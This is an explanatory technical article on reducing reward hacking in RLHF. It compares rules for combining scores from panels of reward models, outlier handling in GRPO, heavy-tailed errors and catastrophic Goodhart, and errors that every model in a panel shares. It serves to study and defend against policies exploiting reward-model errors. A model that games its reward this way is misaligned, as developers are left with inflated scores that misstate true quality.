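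Using the median means treating E as noise. Reward models A, B, C and D all score y3 at about 1, and E's score of −1.5 affects the median no more than a score of 0.8 would.

Taking the minimum discards E's 4.0 for y2, because B's score of 0.2 is lower, but uses E's −1.5 for y3 as the reward. This makes sense if E has correctly detected a flaw in y3. If E is faulty, its low score steers the policy away from the response that the other four models score highest.

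The two penalties lower a response's reward when E disagrees with the other models, whether E scores it above or below them, so they favor y1, the only response on which all five models agree. If the penalty is too small, with λ below about 0.11, y2 wins again.

### How far one outlier moves the reward

A simpler case shows how much one model can affect the combined reward under each rule. Suppose four models score a response 0 and the fifth scores it either 3 or −3.

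| Rule | Reward if the fifth score is 3 | Reward if the fifth score is −3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| Median | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | −3.00 |
| Mean − standard deviation | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | −0.12 | −1.32 |

Under both penalties, the response gets a lower reward when the fifth model gives it 3 than when all five give it 0. With the standard deviation, this happens for any positive score from the fifth model. With the variance and a λ of 0.5, a positive outlier raises the reward if it is less than 2.5 points above the other scores and lowers it if it is further away. If only the fifth model correctly gives an excellent answer a high score, training will therefore steer the policy away from that answer.

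This tradeoff may be acceptable when most high outliers are mistakes, which is likely late in training, after the policy has had time to find them. It is a bad one if the developer added the fifth model specifically to detect something the others can't.

### The first systematic test

Coste and colleagues published the first systematic test of such rules for language models in October 2023. They compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model that the AlpacaFarm project had trained on human preferences. It labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version, the team flipped 25% of those labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

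Each panel had five reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each. All five started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels. They differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data.

In best-of-n sampling with 12,500 responses per prompt, the panels achieved gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. With noisy labels, the gain was up to about 75%. Taking the minimum or applying the variance penalty led to no overoptimization, with or without noisy labels. Taking the mean did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, and the gold score fell as more responses were sampled.

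Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model's scale is arbitrary. The win rates in the paper's appendix are more informative and show a more modest benefit. With noisy labels, the gold model scored the panel's pick higher than a single model's pick on 57.8% of prompts when the panel used the mean, 58.3% with the minimum and 58.2% with the variance penalty, where 50% would be a tie. By this measure, having a panel helped somewhat, but the choice of rule made almost no difference.

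Results differed more between the rules in reinforcement learning. With the smallest reward models (7 million parameters) and noisy labels, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons with single models, against 57.9% for the minimum and 59.0% for the variance penalty. With the largest (1.3 billion), the mean won 56.2% and the variance penalty 63.1%.

Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss in gold score, while a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2. The mean fell in between and did best with 0.1 when labels were noisy. The smaller coefficient is probably the most useful result for a developer, because a weaker KL penalty leaves the policy more room to improve.

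Coste and colleagues also measured how much the five models disagreed about the policy's responses. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy was trained on the mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty, even with λ at 0.1. This supports the idea that a policy trained on the mean drifts towards responses that some of the models overrate, though it isn't independent proof, because the penalty directly rewards the policy for low variance.

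The sample answers show that combining scores can reduce repetition without preventing factual errors. When asked for the closest airport to Seattle, a policy trained on a single reward model named the right one but repeatedly called it "a major hub". Policies trained on the minimum score and the variance penalty were much less repetitive, but they placed the airport 43 and 70 miles from the city, respectively, when it is about 14 miles away.

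Panels of four reward models did noticeably better than panels of three, but adding a fifth helped little. Most reasonable values of λ worked about equally well.

### Why the next study was less optimistic

Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues reached the less favorable conclusion that panels reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Three differences between the experiments help explain the different conclusions.

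The experiments differ first in the source of their labels. In Coste's experiment, the reward models were trained on labels from the same gold model that later graded the final policy. The added noise was random, so it contained no pattern for the reward models to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for two of their tasks. These can contain consistent biases, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every model on a panel can learn and exaggerate the same bias.

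The teams also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues tracked the gold score along training runs that usually lasted 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty, for 20,000 steps on the two human-preference tasks, which was roughly enough for training to converge. A policy that stops early may not yet have found all the errors it could exploit. (Coste and colleagues did extend one experiment to 10,000 steps, and the panels' results remained stable.)

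Longer training with a weak KL penalty exposed clear failures. On the Helpfulness task with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues halved the penalty's coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025. A larger reward model then scored the resulting policies:

| Reward used in training | Score with coefficient 0.05 | Score with coefficient 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | 1.50 | 0.04 |
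| Mean of five pretraining seeds | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Using a panel of reward models with different pretraining made the policy's decline much smaller but did not prevent it. With larger reward models, policies trained on such panels did not decline on this measure.

Eisenstein and colleagues also read the policies' responses and found undesirable patterns that every model on the panel rewarded. A drop in the judge's score can't reveal such a pattern if the judge rewards it too. The team found more reward hacking when the judge was PaLM 2, which had not been trained on the same preference data, than when it was T5.

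### Which rule worked best

Eisenstein and colleagues also ran their best-of-n comparison with three rules other than the mean. The table gives the win rates of panels with different pretraining seeds.

| Task and model size | Mean | Mean − standard deviation | Median | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 220M | 72.1% | 73.1% | 71.5% | 72.7% |
| TL;DR, 770M | 85.0% | 84.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% |
| TL;DR, 3B | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
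| Helpfulness, 220M | 75.2% | 74.8% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Helpfulness, 770M | 79.2% | 77.9% | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Helpfulness, 3B | 81.6% | 79.7% | 79.8% | 79.2% |

Every rule beat the average single model in every row. The mean narrowly came first in five of the six rows. In the sixth, TL;DR with the smallest models, the two more cautious rules did slightly better. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement may be a bigger problem in that setting.

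In reinforcement learning, the methods did not rank in a consistent order. On TL;DR, with the largest models and the weakest KL penalty, panels whose members had different pretraining scored 2.43 with the median, 2.40 with the standard deviation penalty and 2.37 with the mean. Panels whose members differed only in fine-tuning scored 2.36 with the mean, 2.21 with the median and 2.17 with the standard deviation penalty.

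These results seem to conflict with Coste's finding that averaging the scores led to overoptimization while more cautious rules did not. The amount of search probably explains part of the difference, because a larger set of responses is more likely to include the rare one that a single model badly overrates. Picking from 64 responses, as Eisenstein and colleagues did on TL;DR, gives a KL divergence of at most 3.2, compared with 8.4 for 12,500 responses.

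Afrin and Shihab proved a bound on this effect for the mean and other weighted averages. Suppose the error in the combined score has variance v and its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. After removing any constant offset for the prompt, the expected overestimate of the best-scoring response among K is at most

√(2 × v × ln K)

With v = 0.5, the bound is about 2.0 for 64 responses and 3.1 for 12,500. It grows slowly, but true quality may grow even more slowly. If the errors have heavier tails, as they would with a model that occasionally fails badly, the bound does not apply and a long search could be much more dangerous.

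The mean is therefore a reasonable default for choosing among a few dozen responses. The case for the minimum or a variance penalty is stronger in long searches and in reinforcement learning with a weak KL penalty.

### Where a variance penalty comes from

Coste's experiment shows that the variance penalty works in practice, but not why it should have that form or how large λ should be. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance penalty from the KL penalty that developers already use.

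If β is the coefficient of the KL penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to

probability under the starting model × e^(r/β)

This formula requires an exact reward r. Hahami and colleagues replace r with a probability distribution over possible rewards. For a panel of five models, the distribution can give each model's score a probability of one fifth. The next step is to choose a single number to use in place of r.

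One answer is to average the factor e^(r/β) over the distribution. This is equivalent to using the reward

β × ln(average of e^(r/β))

The exponential function gets steeper as the reward rises, so a possible reward above the mean raises this average more than one equally far below the mean lowers it. The result is never below the mean, so uncertainty raises the response's score. This calculation is right if the developer trusts the distribution and accepts e^(r/β) as the measure of a response's worth.

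The other answer assumes that the distribution itself may be wrong. An imaginary adversary can shift probability towards lower rewards, but pays a cost equal to β times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original. Under the adversary's best strategy, the reward becomes

−β × ln(average of e^(−r/β))

This is never above the mean, so uncertainty now brings a penalty. When the distribution is normal, both formulas become simple:

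with trust in the distribution: reward = mean + variance / (2β)

with an adversary: reward = mean − variance / (2β)

The same five scores can therefore justify a bonus if the developer trusts their distribution, or a penalty if the developer wants protection in case the distribution is too favorable. Reward hacking is a reason to want protection, because training pushes the policy toward responses whose scores are too high.

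Three of the familiar rules are special cases of the formula with an adversary. As β becomes very large, the penalty for changing the distribution keeps the adversary close to the original one, and the reward approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the probability on the lowest score, and the reward approaches the minimum. For a normal distribution, the formula gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). The derivation does not include the median.

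The scores from models A to E show how the normal approximation can go wrong. With β = 1, the exact formula gives rewards of 0.80 for y1, 0.51 for y2 and −0.19 for y3. The normal approximation is the variance penalty with λ = 0.5, which gave y2 a reward of −0.057. That is lower than all five scores for y2, so no redistribution of probability among them could give an average that low. The error arises because E's very high score raises the variance and therefore the penalty, but has little effect on the result of the exact formula.

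Hahami and colleagues show the same problem in an example with ten models. They still recommend the normal version as the default, because the distribution's shape is hard to estimate from a small panel. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five models.

The suggested value of λ also looks doubtful in practice. With the KL coefficient of 0.01 from Coste's experiment, the formula gives λ = 50, which is 100 times the value of 0.5 that worked there and would deduct about 110 points from y2. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the adversary and the KL penalty need not share the same β, and that they set the two equal for simplicity. They also suggest that a hand-tuned λ may be correcting for badly calibrated variances. The paper is purely theoretical and includes no experiment to test whether its default trains a better policy.

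### Uncertainty without a panel

Running five reward models on every response takes a lot of compute. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes UARM, which is designed to avoid this by getting both a score and a measure of its uncertainty from one model. The model predicts several quantiles of the rating a response would receive, such as the median. A technique called conformal prediction then uses held-out ratings to choose intervals wide enough to contain the true rating 90% of the time. A wide interval means the score is unreliable.

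UARM uses these intervals in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt and compares them. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. UARM changes the formula to

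advantage = S / (S + N) × (score − group mean) / √S

Here S is the estimated variance of true quality within the group, and N is the noise variance implied by the response's interval. The first factor is one half when N equals S and one tenth when N is nine times S. An uncertain response therefore has little influence on training, whether its score is high or low. A variance penalty, by contrast, discourages uncertain responses.

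Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses to a request for a brief tip. A long, repetitive answer scores 20.0 and a good, concise one scores 8.0. The group's mean is 9.0, so ordinary GRPO gives the long answer an advantage of 1.66 and the concise one −0.15. UARM would shrink the long answer's advantage if the interval for its score was wide. But UARM's formula still uses the group mean, which includes the 20.0, so the concise answer would remain below the mean and training would still discourage it.

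In their published experiments, Pan and colleagues measured only how well UARM predicts ratings. On each of three datasets, they selected the half of the test responses with the least uncertain scores and calculated how much of the variance in ratings each model explained. UARM explained 54%, 79% and 99%, compared with 40%, 63% and 88% for a conventional ensemble. The closest competitors were only 2 to 3 percentage points behind.

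The abstract claims that UARM reduces reward hacking, but the paper reports no results from training a policy and leaves such tests to future work. The 90% guarantee also holds only for responses like those in the calibration set. Policy training produces responses increasingly unlike those, so the intervals could become too narrow during training, when the developer most needs them.

The other method, which Ramé and colleagues proposed in *WARM* (2024), averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models to make one network. Scoring a response then takes one run instead of one per model. Hahami and colleagues note that this loses the spread of scores, so the developer can no longer see when one of the original models disagrees. Eisenstein and colleagues add that *WARM* covered only models that share their pretraining, which are less diverse than models pretrained separately.

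### Six rules on one mathematics test

In August 2026, Afrin and Shihab used their test on school mathematics problems to compare six rules for combining the scores of five reward models. The rules included taking the mean, taking the minimum, penalizing uncertainty and using only the best single model.

The other two rules are meant to account for errors that the models share. Covariance weighting estimates how the models' errors vary together and chooses weights that minimize the variance of the combined error, which can give less weight to models that make the same mistakes. CARE, a method by Zhao and colleagues, is meant to separate true quality from hidden factors that influence several models at once. The team chose the best single model and tuned the other rules on separate problems, then tested all six rules on 120 new problems.

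| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
| Minimum | 13 of 120 |
| Uncertainty penalty | 13 of 120 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 of 120 |
| Mean | 12 of 120 |
| CARE | 11 of 120 |
| Best single model | 9 of 120 |

None of the rules was reliably better or worse than the mean at choosing correct answers. The three rules at the top of the table each differed from the mean by one problem, with a 95% interval from 1.7 percentage points worse to 4.2 points better.

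The rules did differ in score inflation, the amount by which the combined score exaggerated the quality of the chosen answer. The best single model inflated scores by 0.104 more than the mean did (95% interval 0.067 to 0.144). Covariance weighting was the only alternative that did not inflate scores more than the mean. A rule can therefore choose equally good answers while overstating their quality more, which would make a rising reward a less reliable sign of progress during training.

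The test was too small to rank the rules. The policy had only 360 million parameters, and only 44 of the 120 problems had any correct answer to find. The search stopped at 32 attempts, well short of the range in which Coste and colleagues saw the mean fail. Afrin and Shihab also did not train a policy on any of the six rules or test the median.

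## Clipping, down-weighting and rejecting outlier scores

The rules so far apply the same formula to every response. A developer can also look for outlier scores first, then discard them, limit their size or give them less weight.

In reward-model training, "outlier" can mean three things, which need different tests and treatment. One model can give a response a score far from the other models' scores, as E does with its 4.0 for y2. One response can get a reward far from those of the other responses to the same prompt, which can happen with a single reward model and may only mean that one answer was right. Or one model's scores can differ from the other models' scores across a whole dataset.

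### Why the usual test fails on a small panel

The textbook test measures each value's distance from the mean in standard deviations and flags anything beyond a threshold, usually 3. The five scores for y2 are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 4.0, with a mean of 1.04 and a standard deviation of 1.48. E's score of 4.0 is only 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the test doesn't flag it, and it wouldn't flag a score of 400 either.

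The reason is that an outlier inflates the standard deviation that the test divides by. If one of n scores lies a distance d from the mean, the deviations of the other n − 1 must add up to d in the opposite direction. Their squares have the smallest total when they share that distance equally, and the total is then d²/(n − 1). The variance is therefore at least (d² + d²/(n − 1))/n, which simplifies to d²/(n − 1). It follows that

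distance from the mean / standard deviation ≤ √(n − 1)

For five models the limit is 2, so a threshold of 3 never flags anything. A panel needs at least 11 models before any score can exceed 3. (The sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1 instead of n, makes the limit for five models even lower, at 1.79.)

Lowering the threshold to 1.9 doesn't solve the problem, because the test's result doesn't depend on the size of the disagreement. If four models score a response 0.30 and the fifth scores it 0.31, the fifth is also exactly 2 standard deviations from the mean.

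A better test uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. For y2 the median is 0.3, and the distances from it are 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 3.7, so the MAD is 0.1. Multiplying the MAD by 1.48 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed values, and here gives 0.148. E's score for y2 is about 25 scaled deviations from the median (3.7/0.148), and its score of −1.5 for y3 is about 16 away.

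This test has the opposite weakness on y1. Three of the five models give exactly 0.8, so the MAD is zero and B's harmless 0.9 is infinitely many deviations from the median. The developer should set a minimum for the MAD, based on how much sound models usually differ. With a minimum of 0.2, B's score for y1 is 0.3 deviations from the median, and E's score for y2 is still 12.

### Trimming and clipping

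Some methods limit the effect of extreme scores without testing whether any score is an outlier. A trimmed mean drops a fixed number of scores from each end and averages the rest. Dropping the highest and lowest of each response's five scores gives 0.80 for y1, 0.33 for y2 and 0.93 for y3, so y3 ranks first, as it does with the median.

Clipping keeps every score but moves extreme ones to the edge of a permitted range. If that range is the panel's median plus or minus 1, E's 4.0 for y2 becomes 1.3, and its −1.5 for y3 becomes −0.1. E then still affects the mean, but less. The width of the range matters a great deal here:

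| Permitted distance from the median | y1 | y2 | y3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.84 | y3 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | y1 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.46 | y2 |

Statisticians compare such methods by their breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can push the result arbitrarily far. With five scores, one bad score can do this to the mean. The trimmed mean withstands one bad score but not two on the same side, and the median withstands two but not three.

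A high breakdown point only guarantees that the combined score stays within a bounded distance of the sound models' scores, which may themselves be wrong.

### Two models with the same fault

Suppose D has the same fault as E and also gives y2 a score of 4.0. Both scores are then only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean. The trimmed mean drops only one of them, so the reward for y2 rises from 0.33 to 1.57. The MAD test still flags both scores, which are about 12 deviations from the median, but only because A, B and C agree so closely.

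If A, B and C instead gave y2 scores of −0.5, 0.3 and 1.1, the MAD test would fail too. When D is sound and gives 0.3, E's faulty score of 4.0 is 3.1 deviations from the median, just above a threshold of 3. When D is also faulty and gives 4.0, both faulty scores are only 1.2 deviations away, because the second one raises the median and roughly doubles the MAD.

If a third model has the fault, the median becomes 4.0, and the test flags the two sound models. Outlier tests therefore depend on faults being unrelated, which is a poor assumption for a panel of similar models. The two DeBERTa-based models in Afrin and Shihab's audit made such similar errors that together they counted as little more than one model.

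### Outlier rewards within a group

Even if the panel's scores are combined sensibly, one response can get a far higher reward than the others. This matters a lot in GRPO, which uses the mean and standard deviation of a group's rewards to calculate every response's advantage.

Suppose seven responses get a reward of 0 and the eighth gets 10. The mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 3.31, so the eighth response has an advantage of 2.65 and the others have −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the eighth reward were 1,000. The limit of √(n − 1) also applies here, and for eight responses it is √7, or 2.65.

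GRPO therefore limits how strongly one absurd reward can encourage a response, but that reward still distorts the advantages of the other seven. Suppose their rewards run from 0 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1. If the eighth reward were 0.3, the best of the seven would have an advantage of 1.60 and the worst −1.60. With an eighth reward of 10, these become −0.28 and −0.47. The gap between them shrinks from 3.21 to 0.19, and because both are now negative, training discourages the best of the seven as well as the worst.

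### Centring on the median

*MC-GRPO* (Kim, 2026) is a method for training with small groups, which developers use when generating many responses per prompt would take too much compute. With only two or four responses, one high reward can raise the mean above the reward of a response that is better than the policy's average, and training then discourages that response. Kim calls this a sign flip. To count sign flips, Kim sampled 128 responses to each of 250 prompts, treated the sign of each advantage in the full sample as correct, and recalculated it from random subsets of 2, 4 and 8 responses. Flips were most common in the smallest subsets, and using the median instead of the mean made them less common.

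Kim also deliberately flipped signs during training, in groups of eight, to test whether flips are harmful. Flipping 5% of the signs cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 4%.

MC-GRPO replaces both the mean and the standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − median) / (MAD + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The method generates one extra response to make the group size odd, so that there is a single middle reward. The response with that reward has an advantage of zero, so leaving it out doesn't change the update, which takes the same compute as before. The table gives accuracy with GRPO first and MC-GRPO second, for three of the five combinations of model and dataset that Kim tested.

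| Model and test | Groups of 2 | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, GSM8K | 78.9% → 83.5% | 81.3% → 84.0% | 84.5% → 84.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 76.6% → 77.9% | 77.3% → 79.7% | 79.0% → 79.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Math-500 | 72.2% → 76.8% | 74.4% → 76.6% | 75.8% → 77.0% |

The gains were largest in small groups and almost disappeared on GSM8K with groups of eight. The extra response doesn't seem to explain the gains. When Kim gave ordinary GRPO an extra response and dropped the one with the smallest advantage, Qwen3-1.7B reached only 79.7% with groups of two and 80.4% with groups of four. The paper's main results list two extra responses for the GSM8K runs with groups of two, but this comparison lists one, so it is unclear how closely the two methods were matched at that size. Training took about 7% longer for Qwen3-1.7B with groups of four and 22% longer for Qwen2.5-7B.

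The formula can also produce extreme advantages when more than half the scores are tied. If three of five answers are right and earn 2 points while the other two earn 0, the median is 2 and the MAD is zero, so the wrong answers get an advantage of −2/ε. With right-or-wrong rewards, the formula therefore needs a minimum value for the MAD, as does the test on panels.

All of Kim's rewards came from programs that check answers, so an unusually high reward usually meant a correct answer in a group of mostly wrong ones. The experiments show that a median baseline works with small samples, but they don't test whether it handles a reward model's mistakes. Kim acknowledges that learned reward models may behave differently.

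### Limiting the outlier as well

Subtracting a robust centre does not fully solve the outlier problem if every response's distance from that centre is then divided by one shared scale. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves that any such method fails in one of two ways. Either the scale stays small and the outlier's advantage grows without limit, or the scale grows enough to contain the outlier and the differences among the other responses' advantages vanish.

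The team's own method, RoVR-GSPO, avoids this by shrinking large distances before it calculates the scale. A reward at distance u from the centre counts as

u / √(1 + (u/κ)²)

This is close to u when the distance is small, and it never exceeds κ. The table compares the approaches on the group of eight, where seven rewards run from 0 to 0.6 and the eighth is 10. The last row sets κ to 1 and uses the plain median as its centre.

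| Centre and scale | Advantage of 0 | Advantage of 0.6 | Advantage of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, standard deviation (GRPO) | −0.47 | −0.28 | 2.64 |
| Median, root-mean-square distance | −0.10 | 0.07 | 2.82 |
| Median, MAD (as in MC-GRPO) | −1.75 | 1.25 | 48 |
| Median, limited distances (simplified RoVR) | −0.83 | 0.61 | 2.50 |

Changing only the centre fixes the signs but leaves almost no difference between the best and worst of the seven. Dividing by the MAD restores the difference, but the outlier then dominates the update. Limiting the distances keeps a useful difference and reduces the outlier's influence, although the update still reinforces the outlier most.

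To calculate its centre, RoVR splits the rewards into blocks, finds a centre for each block that gives distant rewards less weight, and combines those centres using a refinement of the median. A simpler method, the median of block means, fails if every block contains a few bad values. Li and colleagues simulated this with 128 numbers in eight blocks, adding 8 to each of 16 numbers. When they spread the bad numbers across all the blocks, the median of block means missed the true centre by about 1.0, no better than the ordinary mean, while RoVR missed by 0.27. When all the bad numbers were in one block, both block methods missed by 0.12.

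Guarding against one bad block and one bad value in each remaining block requires at least three blocks of three responses, so a group of fewer than nine can't have both protections.

The team also tested the method on 5,000 groups of 16 saved scores from InternLM2, an open reward model. They shifted one score in each group by 16 times the standard deviation of all the saved scores. Ordinary normalization kept 3.6% of the original contrast between the other 15 responses, and a robust centre alone kept 3.5%. Adding the limit on distances raised this to 52%. The shift was extreme, at over 100 times the typical spread within a group. With a shift a quarter as large, ordinary normalization kept 14.5% of the contrast, and the method with the limit kept 52.9%.

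In full training runs on mathematics, RoVR-GSPO had a higher average accuracy than GSPO, a variant of GRPO, in all 20 comparisons. With InternLM2 as the reward model, its average gain over five tests was 4.0 percentage points for a Qwen model and 2.0 for an OLMo model. Only part of this fairly modest gain comes from better handling of outlier rewards, because RoVR-GSPO also changes how training measures shifts in token probabilities. For the Qwen model, the reward change alone added 1.0 point, and the token-probability change alone added 2.2. The reward change left accuracy the same on one of the five tests and slightly lowered it on another.

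*Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by the same team. It uses a similar robust centre but divides by the ordinary standard deviation, so one extreme reward can still shrink the differences among the rest.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

A reward model's errors may regularly include extreme values. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as x grows, the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above zero. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the KL penalty may not limit the effect of heavy-tailed errors.

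Their proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the starting model but very occasionally produces a response with a huge reward. Suppose it gives a total probability of 5/t to responses with rewards above t. This adds about 5 points or more to the average reward, whatever t is. The KL divergence is roughly

(5/t) × ln((5/t) / probability of exceeding t under the starting model)

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of exceeding t is e^(−√t), with a lighter one, where it is e^(−t).

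| Rewards above | New probability | KL, heavy tail | KL, lighter tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.13 | 4.97 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 0.015 | 5.00 |

The policy therefore incurs almost no KL penalty when the tail is heavy. If the huge rewards are scoring errors, the average reward can rise without limit while true quality stays at the starting model's level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimize for it.

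The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, the researchers examined two open ones, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched directly for text that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best example 1% of the time would have gained only about 0.02 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

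Light tails are reassuring only if the errors are also unrelated to true quality. In that case, the paper proves that weakening the KL penalty lets true quality rise without limit, if quality has no upper bound. Gao's experiments showed that real policies still overoptimize. Kwa and colleagues suspect that responses with large scoring errors also tend to be worse.

Later work supports the focus on tails. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the tail of the distribution of the gap between a measure and the true goal determines whether over-optimizing the measure is useless or harmful.

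*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in a response's probability much more heavily. In the heavy-tailed example above, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 21 for rewards above 1,000 and 296 for rewards above 100,000, so the penalty grows as the trick gets more extreme. The paper proves that limiting this divergence also limits the gain in reward for a broad class of heavy tails, including the one in the example.

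They also find that best-of-n sampling is less exposed to a heavy tail than training with a KL penalty. With the same heavy tail, their bound on the reward gain grows as (ln n)², so sampling 12,500 responses instead of 64 raises the bound about fivefold.

In their training experiments, KL penalties gave unstable results when rewards were heavy-tailed, while higher-order Rényi penalties kept the reward more closely in line with a stronger reward model's scores. But the team had to create the heavy tails by raising rewards to the sixth, eighth or tenth power or by adding noise. They say common open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts.

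When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed values is very large, the cause is usually one extreme value. If the errors in a panel's scores are heavy-tailed, a very high mean is therefore more likely to come from one model's large error than from high scores from most of the models, which is a good reason to trim or clip the scores.

A bounded reward also rules out catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can cause new problems when real outcomes have heavy tails. For instance, a trading program with clipped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one, so training would not teach it to treat the ruinous loss as worse.

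### One model across a whole dataset

Tests on single responses are a poor way to find a model that consistently differs from the panel. Suppose a model scores responses 0.2 points above the panel's median on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. No single score would look odd. Over 1,000 prompts with one response each, the average difference has a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.2 is more than six standard errors from zero.

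A statistically significant difference in scores may not be important. The remedy for a constant offset is recalibration, but if the difference appears only on certain kinds of response, the model should be investigated.

Discarding a dissenting model's outlier scores one at a time is probably the worst way to handle them. It would remove E's scores for y2 and y3 and keep its score for y1, the only response on which E agrees with the other models. The developer would still be paying to run E but would use its scores only when they added nothing to the others.

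### The cost of rejecting outliers

A rule that removes every outlier also removes any correct score that is far from the rest. In the yogurt example, if the other models had all been copies of the faulty one, a good outlier test would have flagged the model that rightly penalized the refusals. It would have flagged that model more strongly the more closely the copies agreed.

The earlier response had scores of 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9 and −2.5. The developer could keep the fifth score, give it less weight, reject it, or set the whole response aside. In this example, down-weighting gives each score a weight of 1/√(1 + d²), where d is the score's distance from the median.

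| Treatment of the fifth score | Reward |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 0.34 |
| Reduced weight | 0.82 |
| Rejection | 1.05 |
| Set aside | None until someone reviews it |

Rejecting a score makes sense when the developer already knows it is meaningless, for example because the reward model received a truncated response. Otherwise, rejection depends on a sharp threshold. A tiny change that pushes a score past the threshold removes it from the calculation entirely, which can cause a large jump in the reward.

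Reducing the weight avoids the jump. The fifth model still lowers the reward, from 1.05 to 0.82, but even a score of −1,000 would lower it only to about 0.8. That is a weakness if the model has detected a serious problem, because the response would still get a positive reward.

A more principled weight comes from the model's record. Assume that either the four models are right and the response deserves 1.05, or the fifth is right and it deserves −2.5. If p is the probability that the fifth model is right, the expected quality is

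1.05 × (1 − p) − 2.5 × p

Rejecting the score is equivalent to setting p to zero, and taking the ordinary mean is equivalent to setting it to one fifth. If 10% of the model's past outliers had proved correct on review, the reward should be about 0.70, and if more than 30% had, it should be negative. An outlier test can't supply p, because it measures only how far a score is from the others.

Setting the response aside means leaving it out of the update and storing it for review. This avoids rewarding a bad response or penalizing a good one, but the policy learns nothing from it and may keep producing similar responses.

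There may also be too many disputed cases for people to review them all. The mathematics runs with RoVR-GSPO used 3,072 responses per step for up to 500 steps. If 2% of those responses were disputed, a 500-step run would produce more than 30,000 cases. People could review a sample, but the rest would still need an automatic rule, and a reduced weight based on the reviewed sample is a sensible choice.

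## Errors that every model shares and disagreement cannot show

Reviewing only the responses that reward models disagree about misses the errors they share. If all five models overrate a response by the same amount, their scores match, so no outlier test flags it. The response gets its high reward without review, and training then makes similar responses more common.

### Splitting each model's error

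A model's calibrated score for a response is the true quality plus an error. Afrin and Shihab split that error into a part that every model has in common and a part that belongs to one model:

score of model j = q + c + uⱼ

Here q is the true quality, c is the shared error and uⱼ is model j's individual error. If every model overrates confident-sounding answers, that error is part of c, but if only model j overrates exclamation marks, the error is part of uⱼ. Unlike a prompt constant, c varies from response to response.

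Assume that the parts are unrelated, average out to zero over the responses, and that all individual errors have the same variance. The mean of J scores is then q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. The individual errors partly cancel but the shared error doesn't, so

error variance of the mean = shared variance + individual variance / J

Disagreement is the variance of the scores around their own mean. Subtracting the mean from model j's score leaves uⱼ − ū, because every score contains the same q and c. The variance of uⱼ − ū is the individual variance times 1 − 1/J, so

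expected disagreement = individual variance × (J − 1) / J

The shared variance has dropped out completely.

The table works through three panels of five models.

| Panel | Shared variance | Individual variance | Error variance of the mean | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Diverse | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Noisy | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

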